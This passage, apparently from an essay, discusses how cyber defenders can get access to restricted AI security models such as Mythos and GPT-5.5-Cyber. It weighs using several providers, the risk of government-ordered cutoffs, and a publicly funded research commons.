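| Who can misuse it | Anyone with the hardware | Approved users, people who steal their accounts, and the developer | Anyone who gets past the laxest provider |
| Whether the defender stays anonymous | Yes, if she runs it on her own machine | No | Rarely, because providers keep records |

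In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was an alternative to Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said it was roughly as capable. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* reports that OpenAI opened the model to the European Union while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to a small group. A European security team that Anthropic had turned down might therefore have got what it needed from OpenAI.

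But two companies in one country are not fully independent. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became available again to a list of American organisations, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that European officials were frustrated that they depended on decisions made in Washington.

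Suppose each of three providers has a 10% chance per year of dropping a particular user for its own reasons. If these chances are independent, she has a 0.1% chance of losing all three. If there is also a 5% chance that their government orders all of them to drop her, the total rises to about 5.1%. Adding more providers in the same country can't bring it below 5%, so she would do better to add one that a different government controls.

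Having several providers also makes misuse harder to prevent, since an attacker needs only one with weak safeguards. Using several providers is still safer than publishing the model weights, because a provider that discovers an attacker can close the account.

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposes another kind of provider, a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions the computing power to work on advanced AI in the open. The commons would draw on public and charitable money, so a defender's access would depend less on any one company's commercial interests. The essay accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. Its models would therefore probably be weaker than those Anthropic and OpenAI reserve for chosen partners.
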